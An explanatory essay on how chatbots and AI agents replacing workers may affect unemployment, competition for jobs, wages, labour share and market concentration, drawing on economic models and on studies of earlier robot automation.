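# Chatbots in place of workers: effects on unemployment, competition for jobs and concentration of economic power

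## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Chatbots are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text. They can draft letters, summarise documents, answer customers and write computer code, all of which employers also pay people to do. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Economists, politicians and the heads of AI companies disagree about how this will affect paid work.

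A chatbot gives a reply, which a person then acts on. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps by using software tools, such as a browser or a company's order database. If a customer wants to change a delivery address, a chatbot can explain how to do it or draft an answer for a clerk to send. An agent can open the order, change the address and confirm it, so the company may not need a clerk for that task. The United Nations panel, a group of 40 experts, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a system that can complete one-hour tasks would be able to complete eight-hour tasks after one to two years.

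### Three claims and the chain between them

People who say that AI will take the jobs may mean any of three things.

One claim is that substitution, the use of AI for a task that a paid person did before, will raise unemployment. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). Amodei sells this technology, and Kahn reads his essay as sincere but also as marketing. Economists are much less willing to commit themselves. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll that asked US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment rates in advanced countries over ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds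 of the answers were "uncertain", a quarter expressed disagreement and fewer than a tenth expressed agreement. Two months later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement announced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They named "large-scale job displacement" as a risk, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026), but gave no number or probability for it.

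Another claim is that people will compete harder for the work that remains, with more applicants for each vacancy, allowing employers to ask for more or pay less. This could happen without a rise in unemployment if people who lose good jobs take worse ones. The people who lose out need not be those whose tasks AI can do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, suggested in a comment on the poll that displaced high-skill workers may adapt better and "take jobs away from low-skill workers". The consultancy Oxford Economics, in *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026), thinks intense competition for a shrinking number of low-skilled roles is improbable, because it would take both huge productivity gains and AI that mainly replaces workers instead of helping them.

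The last claim is that replacing workers with chatbots could concentrate money and influence. If thousands of employers rent the same few models, some of what they used to pay in wages goes to the models' suppliers. Amodei warned in his essay of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and of the political influence that comes with them, as Fortune (2026) reported. The United Nations panel warns that AI could shift wealth from labour to capital unless countries invest in skills and labour-market institutions. It adds that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could weaken democratic accountability.

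The combined claim is that AI becomes able to do a task reliably, and employers use it to cut staff instead of producing more. The people they dismiss, or never hire, do not find comparable work, so they crowd into other occupations and hold wages down there. On this account, a larger share of national income then goes to business owners, and a few AI suppliers collect much of it.

Any link can fail while the others hold. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) breaks the first half of the story into three premises (AI becomes capable enough, employers adopt it fast, too few new jobs appear) and finds serious people who deny each one. Some doubt that employers will adopt AI fast, because if a model is right 99 percent of the time and nobody knows where the errors are, someone may still have to check all of its work. Others accept the first two premises but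 expect new jobs to outnumber the lost ones.

The later claims are just as independent of one another, so evidence for one is not evidence for the next. If a dozen suppliers sold nearly identical models at close to cost, many people could lose their jobs without making the AI companies rich, since the savings would go to employers or their customers. Or every office worker might keep a job but be unable to do it without a subscription from one of two firms, which would concentrate economic power without any job loss.

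### Tasks, jobs, and two ways to use a machine

A job consists of several tasks, so it won't necessarily vanish because AI can do some of them. A radiologist reads scans, but also talks to other doctors and decides what to examine next. Software that reads scans well takes over only part of that work, and Tawil notes that demand for radiologists has grown.

Automating enough tasks can still eliminate jobs. Tawil gives the stylised example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to supervise them. Output per worker rises, but employment falls from four to one unless the shop finds other work for the remaining three.

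Economists contrast substitution with augmentation, in which AI helps a person do a task and leaves the person in charge of it. In a passage that Kahn quotes, Amodei similarly distinguishes "cost savings", meaning the same output from fewer people, from "innovation", meaning more output from the same number. Whether AI substitutes for workers or augments them does not by itself determine whether jobs are lost. Suppose an AI assistant enables each of an agency's ten translators to produce 25 percent more, which is pure augmentation. If the agency's orders stay the same, eight translators can now do the work of ten. If lower prices bring in 25 percent more orders, the agency still needs all ten.

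Whether chatbots reduce employment depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. The labour economist David Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is nearly limitless. Tawil doubts that this is true in every field, because firms would not necessarily sue each other twice as often if lawyers cost half as much.

### Keynes and the lump of labour

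The worry that machines will replace workers is much older than computers. John Maynard Keynes popularised its usual name, "technological unemployment", in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), meaning unemployment that arises because ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times as high within a century, with perhaps a fifteen-hour working week to share out the remaining work.

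The usual reply to such fears is that they commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, which means they treat the amount of work as fixed, so that any work a machine does must be taken from someone's job. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, a recent essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a financial stake in AI, argues that human wants have no fixed limit, so the amount of work has none either. On this account, when automation makes some goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, and the sellers of those things hire. Tawil reports that three in five American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which gives the argument some historical support.

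The objection correctly answers the crude argument that if AI does more, people must do less, but Keynes did not make that argument. His definition compares how fast we find ways to save labour with how fast we find new uses for it. It allows for any amount of new work, provided that the work arrives late, and seventy-eight years is a long time for workers to wait for new professions. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* accepts the lump-of-labour point but still warns of a real risk that governments and central banks will act too slowly to repair the short-term damage.

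In the past, people got the new work because machines could not do it. If AI can also learn the new tasks, the total amount of work may grow without limit while the amount that needs a human does not. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, answers that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 and the catastrophe has not come (Fortune, 2026). This reply seems weak to the extent that the systems of 2012 could classify images but not draft a contract. Whether the new tasks will stay human depends on future AI capabilities, which the lump-of-labour objection does not address.

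### What the unemployment rate counts

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who is either employed or unemployed. In the United States, it is estimated from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains the rules. Interviewers ask people what they did in a particular week, not whether they are unemployed, and a computer classifies them from their answers. Apart from workers waiting to be recalled from a layoff, people count as unemployed only if they had no job, could have started one, and had actively looked for work in the previous four weeks. Applying for a job or going to an interview counts as actively looking, but reading job advertisements or attending a training course does not.

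These are reasonable rules, but several of the people who matter most here fall outside them.

The unemployment rate can fall even when nobody finds work. If a copywriter loses her job to a chatbot, applies elsewhere for six months and gives up, she is no longer counted in the labour force four weeks after her last application. With 100 people in the labour force and five of them unemployed, the rate is 5 percent. If one of the five stops looking, four out of 99 are unemployed, and the rate drops to about 4 percent.

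If she instead takes a few shifts in a café, any work for pay during the survey week makes her employed. She is then no longer counted as unemployed in the headline rate, though her problem may remain.

A graduate whom nobody hires counts as unemployed if he is searching and available for work, but not if he stays at university for another degree because vacancies have become scarce. Even when he does count, his unemployment is hard to trace to AI. The Bureau records the occupation of an unemployed person's last job, and he has not had one. There is also no layoff to record when a firm simply stops recruiting juniors.

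Broader measures capture some of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The unemployment rate and beyond* (2008) describes one called U-6, which adds two groups to the unemployed: people who want a job and have looked recently but not in the past four weeks, and people who work part time because they could not get full-time hours. U-6 would include the copywriter for at least the first year after she stopped looking, if she still wanted a job. It would also include her while she worked part time in the café, if she wanted full-time hours. It would not include a lawyer who now works full time as a receptionist.

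The survey's estimate of total unemployment has a 90 percent chance of falling within about 300,000 people of the true figure. That error is small compared with total unemployment, which ranged from 7 to 15 million Americans over the past decade, but it is large enough to hide a serious rise in unemployment in a single occupation or age group.

### Labour share and market concentration

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It can fall while wages rise. If an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers, the labour share is 60 percent. If AI raises output to 120 and workers' pay to 66, workers are 10 percent better off, but their share has dropped to 55 percent. A falling labour share shows that owners gained relative to workers, but not which owners gained. It would fall by the same amount whether the gains went to a thousand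 small firms or to one giant.

For that one needs a measure of market concentration, the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. Competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI: square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. An example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* has four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which gives

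900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms a heavy weight in the index. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the index would rise to 3,400. US authorities call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

A high HHI is a warning sign of market power, the ability to hold prices above cost or wages below the value of what workers produce without losing customers or staff. It does not prove market power, since two firms with interchangeable products may still undercut each other. The index also depends on how the market is defined, and a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that a narrow enough definition can make even a competitive market look concentrated. In AI, "chatbots", "models that businesses rent" and "coding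 assistants" are separate markets, each with a different index. Because the index covers one market at a time, it also does not capture vertical integration, in which one company owns the chips, the data centres and the model.

### Telling AI's effect from everything else

If employment among young programmers fell after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI may be the reason, but interest rates also rose that year, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers look for a comparison group, meaning similar workers whom AI affects little or whom it reached later. The standard way to use one is difference-in-differences. If employment of young workers falls by 10 percent in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and by 4 percent in occupations where it can do little, the 4 percent is attributed to interest rates and other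 factors that affected both groups, and the remaining 6 percentage points are the estimated effect of AI. This estimate relies on the assumption that, without AI, employment in both groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers can check whether it did so in earlier years, but they cannot rule out a later shock, such as a slump in the software industry, that affected only one group.

The method measures employment relative to a comparison group. Tawil cites a Stanford preprint of November 2025 that found a "16 percent relative decline in employment" among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This does not mean that 16 percent of them lost their jobs, and the figure cannot be converted into a national unemployment rate. A relative decline can occur because employment falls in the exposed occupations or because it rises in the comparison occupations. If displaced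 workers find jobs in the comparison occupations, employment there rises and the gap overstates the damage. If they only push down pay there, AI has harmed the comparison group too, but a study that counts only jobs will not detect it.

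## What economic models say about jobs and wages

Economists use models to study how automation affects the economy as a whole. These models are sets of equations for how firms hire, what they pay and what their customers buy. Comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones cannot show whether there will be more or less work for people overall, because some effects of automation, such as lower prices, reach everybody. A model shows only what follows from its assumptions, but that is useful here because people who expect mass unemployment and people who expect higher wages often assume different things about how cheap AI is, how fast it arrives or who spends the money it saves.

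### Tasks that machines take over and tasks that people gain

Economists usually start with a model of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or capital, meaning machines and software. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and arranging the transport. Automation means that capital can now do a task that only people could do before.

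Automating a task has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces demand because employers need fewer people for that task. The productivity effect increases it: production becomes cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do.

To see which effect wins, Acemoglu and Restrepo look at the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour:

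wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the materials they buy. Automation can raise value added, but in this model it always lowers the labour share in the automating industry. Labour demand therefore falls whenever the labour share shrinks by a larger proportion than value added grows.

In the simplest version of the model, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 percent of all tasks, and machines then take over some of them, cutting people's share to 50 percent. Value added has to grow by a fifth to keep the wage bill unchanged. If the machines do their new tasks only 5 percent more cheaply than people did, value added grows by about half a percent and the wage bill falls by 16 percent. To keep the wage bill from falling, the machines would have to do those tasks at roughly a sixth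 of the human cost.

Economists call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but saves little. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this kind of automation, rather than "brilliant" technology, threatens labour. A mediocre chatbot that costs slightly less than the staff it replaced may be worse for workers as a group than an excellent one that costs almost nothing. The risk is greatest where wages were already low, because replacing low-paid workers saves little.

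New tasks are the third part of the model. When a technology creates work in which people have an advantage over machines, labour demand and the labour share both rise, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. The new work included jobs for machinists, conductors and repairmen in the nineteenth century, and for programmers and database designers later. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But nothing in the model guarantees that new tasks will appear in time to offset displacement, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement has been stronger and reinstatement weaker over the last three decades than in the decades before.

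*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) formalizes the worry that AI will learn the new tasks too. It breaks work into much smaller pieces than job descriptions do. Its example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, which consists of deciding what one wants, writing a text, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before chatbots. On this view, innovation mostly recombines old pieces, so an AI that can do the pieces can do both the old job and the new one, and the reinstatement effect disappears when workers most need new jobs.

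### A support centre with a chatbot

The productivity effect depends on the elasticity of demand, and a single employer makes this easier to see than a whole economy does. Suppose 100 support workers handle all of a company's customer contacts. The company introduces a chatbot that handles 40 percent of them, at one eighth of the cost of a contact with a person. The average cost of a contact becomes

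0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.65,

or 65 percent of the old cost, while the labour needed per contact falls to 60 percent. If the price follows the cost, the number of jobs is

jobs = 100 × 0.6 × 0.65^(−e),

where e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1 percent.

If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, about 74 jobs remain. If it is 1, 92 remain. If it is 2, customers want so many more contacts that the company needs 142 people, even though the chatbot still handles four in ten contacts. The number of jobs stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.2.

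With so-so automation, where the chatbot costs 90 percent as much as a person instead of an eighth, the same formula gives an average cost of 96 percent of the original. The elasticity would then have to exceed 12 to save all the jobs. With e at 2, only about 65 of the 100 would remain. Even a free chatbot would reduce employment in this example if the elasticity were below 1.

The price may also fall by less than the cost. If the company has enough market power to keep half of the saving as profit, the break-even elasticity rises from 1.2 to about 2.7. Competition among employers therefore affects jobs as well as profits.

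For customer support, the optimistic case looks hard to reach. Hardly anyone buys support on its own; it comes with something else, such as a phone contract. If support makes up 5 percent of the contract's cost, a 35 percent saving on support makes the contract less than 2 percent cheaper. Even if demand for phone contracts has an elasticity of 2, that brings in under 4 percent more customers, and about 62 of the 100 jobs survive. The company might also offer longer hours or more patient help, which would restore some jobs. A translation agency or a software house sells the work being automated, so it has a better chance of attracting enough new demand to offset the job losses.

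### Unemployment, lower pay or a different job

These results don't give an unemployment rate, because a 16 percent fall in the wage bill could mean 16 percent fewer workers at the old wage, the same number of workers earning 16 percent less, or something in between. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not specify the split between job losses and wage cuts, but note that it depends on how willing people are to work at different wages and on imperfections in the labour market.

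In a labour market without imperfections, there would be no lasting unemployment. Wages would fall until employers wanted to hire everyone still willing to work at that wage. Some people would decide that the job was no longer worth it and leave the labour force. Displaced workers become unemployed only if something stops or slows this adjustment.

Wage rigidity can lead employers to hire fewer people instead of cutting pay. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, partly because angry staff work badly and the best of them leave. Minimum wages and union contracts also limit how low pay can go.

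Finding a new job takes time even when there are enough vacancies. Suppose 2 percent of the workforce lose their jobs to AI each year, on top of ordinary turnover, and each takes three months to find another. Then an extra 0.5 percent of the workforce is looking for work at any moment. If the search takes nine months, the figure is 1.5 percent.

The rise in unemployment also depends on how quickly jobs disappear. If AI eliminates a tenth of all jobs over twenty years and each displaced worker needs six months to find a new one, unemployment is a quarter of a percentage point higher during those years. If the same losses happen over two years, it is 2.5 points higher, and probably more, because finding a job takes longer when so many people are looking at once.

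Skill mismatch lengthens the job search further. A dismissed copywriter cannot quickly retrain as an electrician. She can keep looking for writing work or take a job that needs little training, which increases competition for those jobs.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an extreme form of this second route. About half of Latin American workers have informal jobs, without contracts or social protection. In the model, when AI gets cheaper and replaces formal workers, the informal sector absorbs people, so the harm is worse jobs rather than unemployment. When AI complements formal workers instead, formal employment grows. The model assumes that people move freely between the two sectors and earn the same wage in both, which rules out unemployment. It therefore cannot establish that all displaced workers would find informal work.

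Finally, laid-off workers may buy less, which reduces total spending. Shops and builders then lose sales and cut jobs that no AI can do. A central bank can counter this by cutting interest rates, which encourages households and firms to borrow and spend. It can cut further if AI is pushing prices down, since inflation is the usual reason for keeping rates high. But rates cannot go far below zero, and lower rates do not retrain workers. An AI investment boom could also raise prices for a while, and the bank might then have to raise rates while office workers were losing their jobs.

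### When machines can do nearly everything

With an elasticity of 2, employment at the support centre rises for most of the chatbot's improvement, then falls to zero. The company employs 142 people when the chatbot handles 40 percent of contacts, 222 at 80 percent, 176 at 95 percent, 56 at 99 percent and none at 100 percent. Someone watching the payroll while it was rising would conclude that chatbots create jobs.

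Korinek and Suh find a similar hump for wages in a whole economy, though for a different reason. They study the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by complexity, for example by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

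The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. Early on, this helps workers, because machines produce plenty of everything they can do, which makes the tasks they cannot do more valuable. But each advance also pushes people into fewer tasks. Eventually so many workers compete for so few tasks that labour is no longer scarcer than machines, and a worker earns only as much as a machine doing the same task.

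How long this takes depends on how much capital there is for the machines' share of the work. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent, reaching the bottom when machines can do about 91 percent. More investment postpones the drop, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulate four versions of it:

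| Scenario | Which tasks machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, while output grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, but a long tail stays human | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

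The simulation takes its dates of 20 and 5 years from guesses that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Its main result is that wages can rise forever if there is always a thick enough tail of tasks that machines cannot do (first row), but collapse if the tail ends, however much people save (next two rows). When Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even with an endless supply of human tasks. A society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests.

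This model has no unemployment because it assumes everyone works at whatever wage the market offers. A wage collapse in the model is still bad news for jobs, because much of it would become unemployment if there were minimum wages or if people refused to work for very little.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) seems at first to reach a much more cheerful conclusion. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that AI becomes able to do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. His model separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size while everything else expands. Producing energy and advancing science are examples of bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are supplementary. In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck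 work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because people do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

Wages cannot rise above the cost of having computers do the same work, because employers will not pay a person more than that. This ceiling stays above zero because computing power used for one task is unavailable for others. Output keeps growing with computing power while wages stay under the ceiling, so labour's share of income approaches zero. According to Restrepo, a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all of today's computers together perform about 10^21, while one estimate puts the long-run limit on computing power at around 10^54.

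Yet he also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce enough to earn the old wages. In a competitive economy, people already work where they produce the most and are paid what they add to output, so workers outside the zone must produce and earn at least that much.

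The two results on whether wages collapse are closer than they look. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation. That wage counts as a collapse because people today already work with a great deal of machinery and earn far more. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the final wage is a little over a third of the initial one.

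In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that going from today's partial automation to full automation may not help workers, even if going from no automation to full automation does. They also question whether workers would still receive what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. And a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo answers that the total of wages and returns to such scarce resources would still rise. That seems right, but workers who own no land may not share in the gain.

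He and his critics agree that the pace of automation matters. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and new abilities arrive suddenly, employment in the affected tasks drops at once, and so does pay for people who have no other task to move to. Sudden automation would cause a lot of unemployment because finding a new job and retraining take time.

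### Rising wages with a falling labour share

When automation is far from complete, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this is the likely outcome.

In a textbook production function, a fall in the labour share can raise or lower the average wage. Let s be the labour share, k the capital per worker, and k^(1−s) the output per worker. The average wage is the labour share times output per worker, or s × k^(1−s). With k at 10, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 50 percent raises the wage from 1.51 to 1.58, but a fall to 20 percent lowers it to 1.26. The labour share that gives the highest wage is somewhere in the middle and depends only on how much capital each worker has.

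Autor and Kausik prove a result of this kind for competitive economies with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output. They estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined, and that the fall in the labour share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. If they are right, further automation should raise wages for a while. But the estimate is for the average wage, which can rise even as workers in particular occupations lose heavily. Under the same formula, pushing the labour share towards zero would lead to very low pay.

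In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), the effect of better AI on wages and the labour share depends on how easily firms can swap AI for labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly firms shift from one input to the other when their relative price changes. In Yango's model, better AI lowers the labour share once this elasticity exceeds 1, but lowers the wage only once it exceeds 1 divided by the income share of physical capital. If physical capital receives a third of income, the second threshold is 3, so wages rise while the labour share falls when the elasticity is between 1 and 3.

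Yango considers values above the wage threshold empirically implausible, which may well be true of past machines. Korinek and Suh assume that a machine is a perfect substitute for a person in any task it can do, which is a large part of why wages collapse in their model once machines can do everything. The empirical estimates cannot show which assumption fits an AI agent that does most of an office job.

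In a later phase, a government that tracked only the wages of employed people could also miss a fall in jobs and total labour income. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks that a person keeps as long as at least one task needs a human. As automation nears completion, fewer such jobs remain and total labour income can shrink, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises because AI makes those workers more productive. Whether this happens depends on how closely AI substitutes for people and how much it augments them.

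### Can firms automate away their own customers?

A more alarming argument is that each firm saves money by replacing its workers, but when all firms do so, they lose customers, because workers are also buyers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where every firm sees the danger and automates anyway.

In a simple example with seven competing firms, a worker costs 100 and an AI system that does the same work costs 80, so a firm saves 20 by replacing one worker. The laid-off worker replaces 30 percent of the lost wage with other income, and spends half of any income on what these firms sell. Each layoff therefore cuts the industry's sales by 35, half of the 70 in lost income. The firm that made the layoff bears only a seventh of that loss, or 5, so it comes out 15 ahead while its six rivals lose 5 each. If all seven firms replace a worker, each saves 20 but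 loses 35 in sales, which leaves it 15 worse off than if none had.

A firm cannot avoid the harm by keeping its workers, because its rivals' layoffs would still hurt it and it would not have the savings. Promises of restraint do not help, since each firm does better by breaking them. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 35, so it would keep its workers. This harm therefore grows with competition, whereas the other fears about AI and economic power mostly concern too little competition.

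Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals, which is 30 in the example. They find that a tax on profits would not change any firm's decision, because it takes the same share of profits whether or not the firm automates.

The arithmetic depends heavily on how much AI saves. If the AI system cost 30 instead of 80, each firm would save 70 and lose 35, so all of them would gain. Firms might still automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that with these numbers, many competitors and tasks that get progressively harder to automate, firms would automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profits. But everyone loses from full automation only if the savings are smaller than the lost sales, which makes that outcome another case of so-so automation.

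Lower prices are a serious objection. In the basic model, firms produce as much after the layoffs as before and sell all of it at a lower price, so people who still have an income get more for their money. The authors measure the damage in money incomes and concede, when they discuss more productive AI, that this understates the gains in real consumption. Much of what looks like pure waste may therefore be a transfer from people who lost their wages to people who kept an income, which harms the first group but doesn't ruin everyone.

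The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the problem disappears if owners spend a large enough fraction of what automation saves. If AI costs 30 and saves 70, they would have to spend half of the saving (35). If AI costs 80, they would have to spend 175 percent of the saving, which is impossible. Owners may also invest profits that they do not spend on consumption, for example in data centres, and the people who build these buy things too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be worse in a model of several industries, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all of them. This seems only half right, since firms and customers can also save money that they then spend in other industries.

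*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which households save, own shares and differ in skill. If automation hits low-skilled workers hard, hinders retraining, makes old equipment obsolete and enriches a narrow group of owners, consumption ends up lower than it would have been without automation. Consumption ends up higher if productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two cases. Bayraktar chose several of the key values as scenarios instead of estimating them, so this placement is tentative, but it suggests that either outcome is possible.

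Lower wages give firms less reason to replace workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this delays the trap but doesn't remove it unless wages fall almost to the cost of the AI, and by then workers have little to spend anyway.

The model's most important omission is probably government and central-bank policy. It covers a single period and has no central bank. If policy kept total spending from falling, one firm's layoffs would no longer reduce its rivals' sales overall, and the trap would be much weaker. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so in the model it doesn't change the incentive to automate. Payments to people who lose their jobs make the trap smaller because they directly replace the lost spending. Either kind of payment would have to arrive quickly, and in a deep slump a central bank may be unable to cut interest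 rates any further.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the trap can be recognised by profits that fall while firms lay off large numbers of workers. In ordinary models of competition, cost-cutting technology raises profits, so this combination would otherwise be hard to explain. They wrote in March 2026 that displacement had not reached the necessary scale or speed, and they describe the trap as a weakness in how competitive economies work, not a crisis already under way.

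## What earlier automation did to workers

Economic models don't settle how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, or whether automation hurts people who already have jobs or people looking for their first one. Economists have studied a few earlier waves of automation closely enough to measure both.

### Industrial robots in the United States

An industrial robot can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding or packing, and works without a human operator. Between 1993 and 2007, US employers added about one robot per thousand workers. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effect on employment and wages by comparing commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work.

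Robot counts existed for industries but not for places, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A zone where a tenth of the workforce makes cars then has an exposure of 2 per thousand, and a zone without car plants has an exposure of 0. If robots reduce employment, the number of jobs should grow more slowly in the first zone.

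An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo measured each industry's robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using robots. This removes purely American causes but not worldwide ones such as competition from China, which they adjusted for separately. They also checked that the exposed zones had not already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

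One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work in an area by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and building firms that lost local customers.

The national effect is smaller, because robots that make cars cheaper in one zone also benefit buyers in other zones. A comparison between zones misses this gain, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to add it back. They estimate that the whole rise in robots over those years lowered the national share of people in work by only about 0.2 percentage points, or 200 people per 100,000, and wages by 0.42 percent. This is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. The estimate depends on the model as well as the data.

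### Germany and the Netherlands

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but about two jobs appeared in other sectors, mainly in firms that sell services to other businesses. Total employment hardly changed. The estimates of both the loss and the gain are too imprecise to distinguish from zero under the more cautious of the study's two error calculations.

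Dauth and colleagues used German social security records, which track individuals, to see who was affected by the loss of manufacturing jobs. Robots made existing manufacturing workers more likely to stay at the same plant. Most of this effect came from workers who changed occupation within the plant, often to a better-paid one. Plants hired fewer young people who had not yet started work in 1994, and this accounted for about half of the net loss of manufacturing jobs.

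These young people found work in services instead, and more of them went to university. Dauth and colleagues think they may have gained in the long run. Some older workers had to leave their plant, and they lost a lot of earnings and did not easily recover.

Unions may explain part of the pattern. In regions with high union membership, workers' tendency to stay at the same plant was twice as strong, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was a third as large, though these regions may also have differed in other ways. Müller and co-authors, however, studied German plants that adopted robots and found no fall in employment for any age group. They concluded that displacement did not depend on age and that the new demand for labour helped young workers most.

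In the Netherlands, automation pushed existing workers out of their jobs. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) used data on Dutch firms' spending on automation of all kinds, not only robots. Firms tend to spend this money in bursts, so the researchers could use a difference-in-differences method to compare how workers fared before and after a burst. Existing workers became more likely to leave their employer after a burst.

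In a 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues estimated that automation cost workers an average of 10 percent of one year's earnings over five years. If one worker in ten bore all of that loss, each would lose a full year's pay. Wage rates hardly changed, so the loss came mainly from time out of work. In another version, Bessen and colleagues found that benefits replaced only part of the lost income, but that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do. Older workers and those in smaller firms lost most. Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers, so chatbots' effect on workers may depend on whether they turn out to be more like automation or more like office computers.

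The results for the two countries differ partly because the researchers used different methods. A study that follows people who already have jobs excludes those firms never hired. But the results do conflict on whether existing workers became more or less likely to leave. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) consider the early response to AI coding assistants closer to the German pattern, with less hiring of juniors and no rise in departures.

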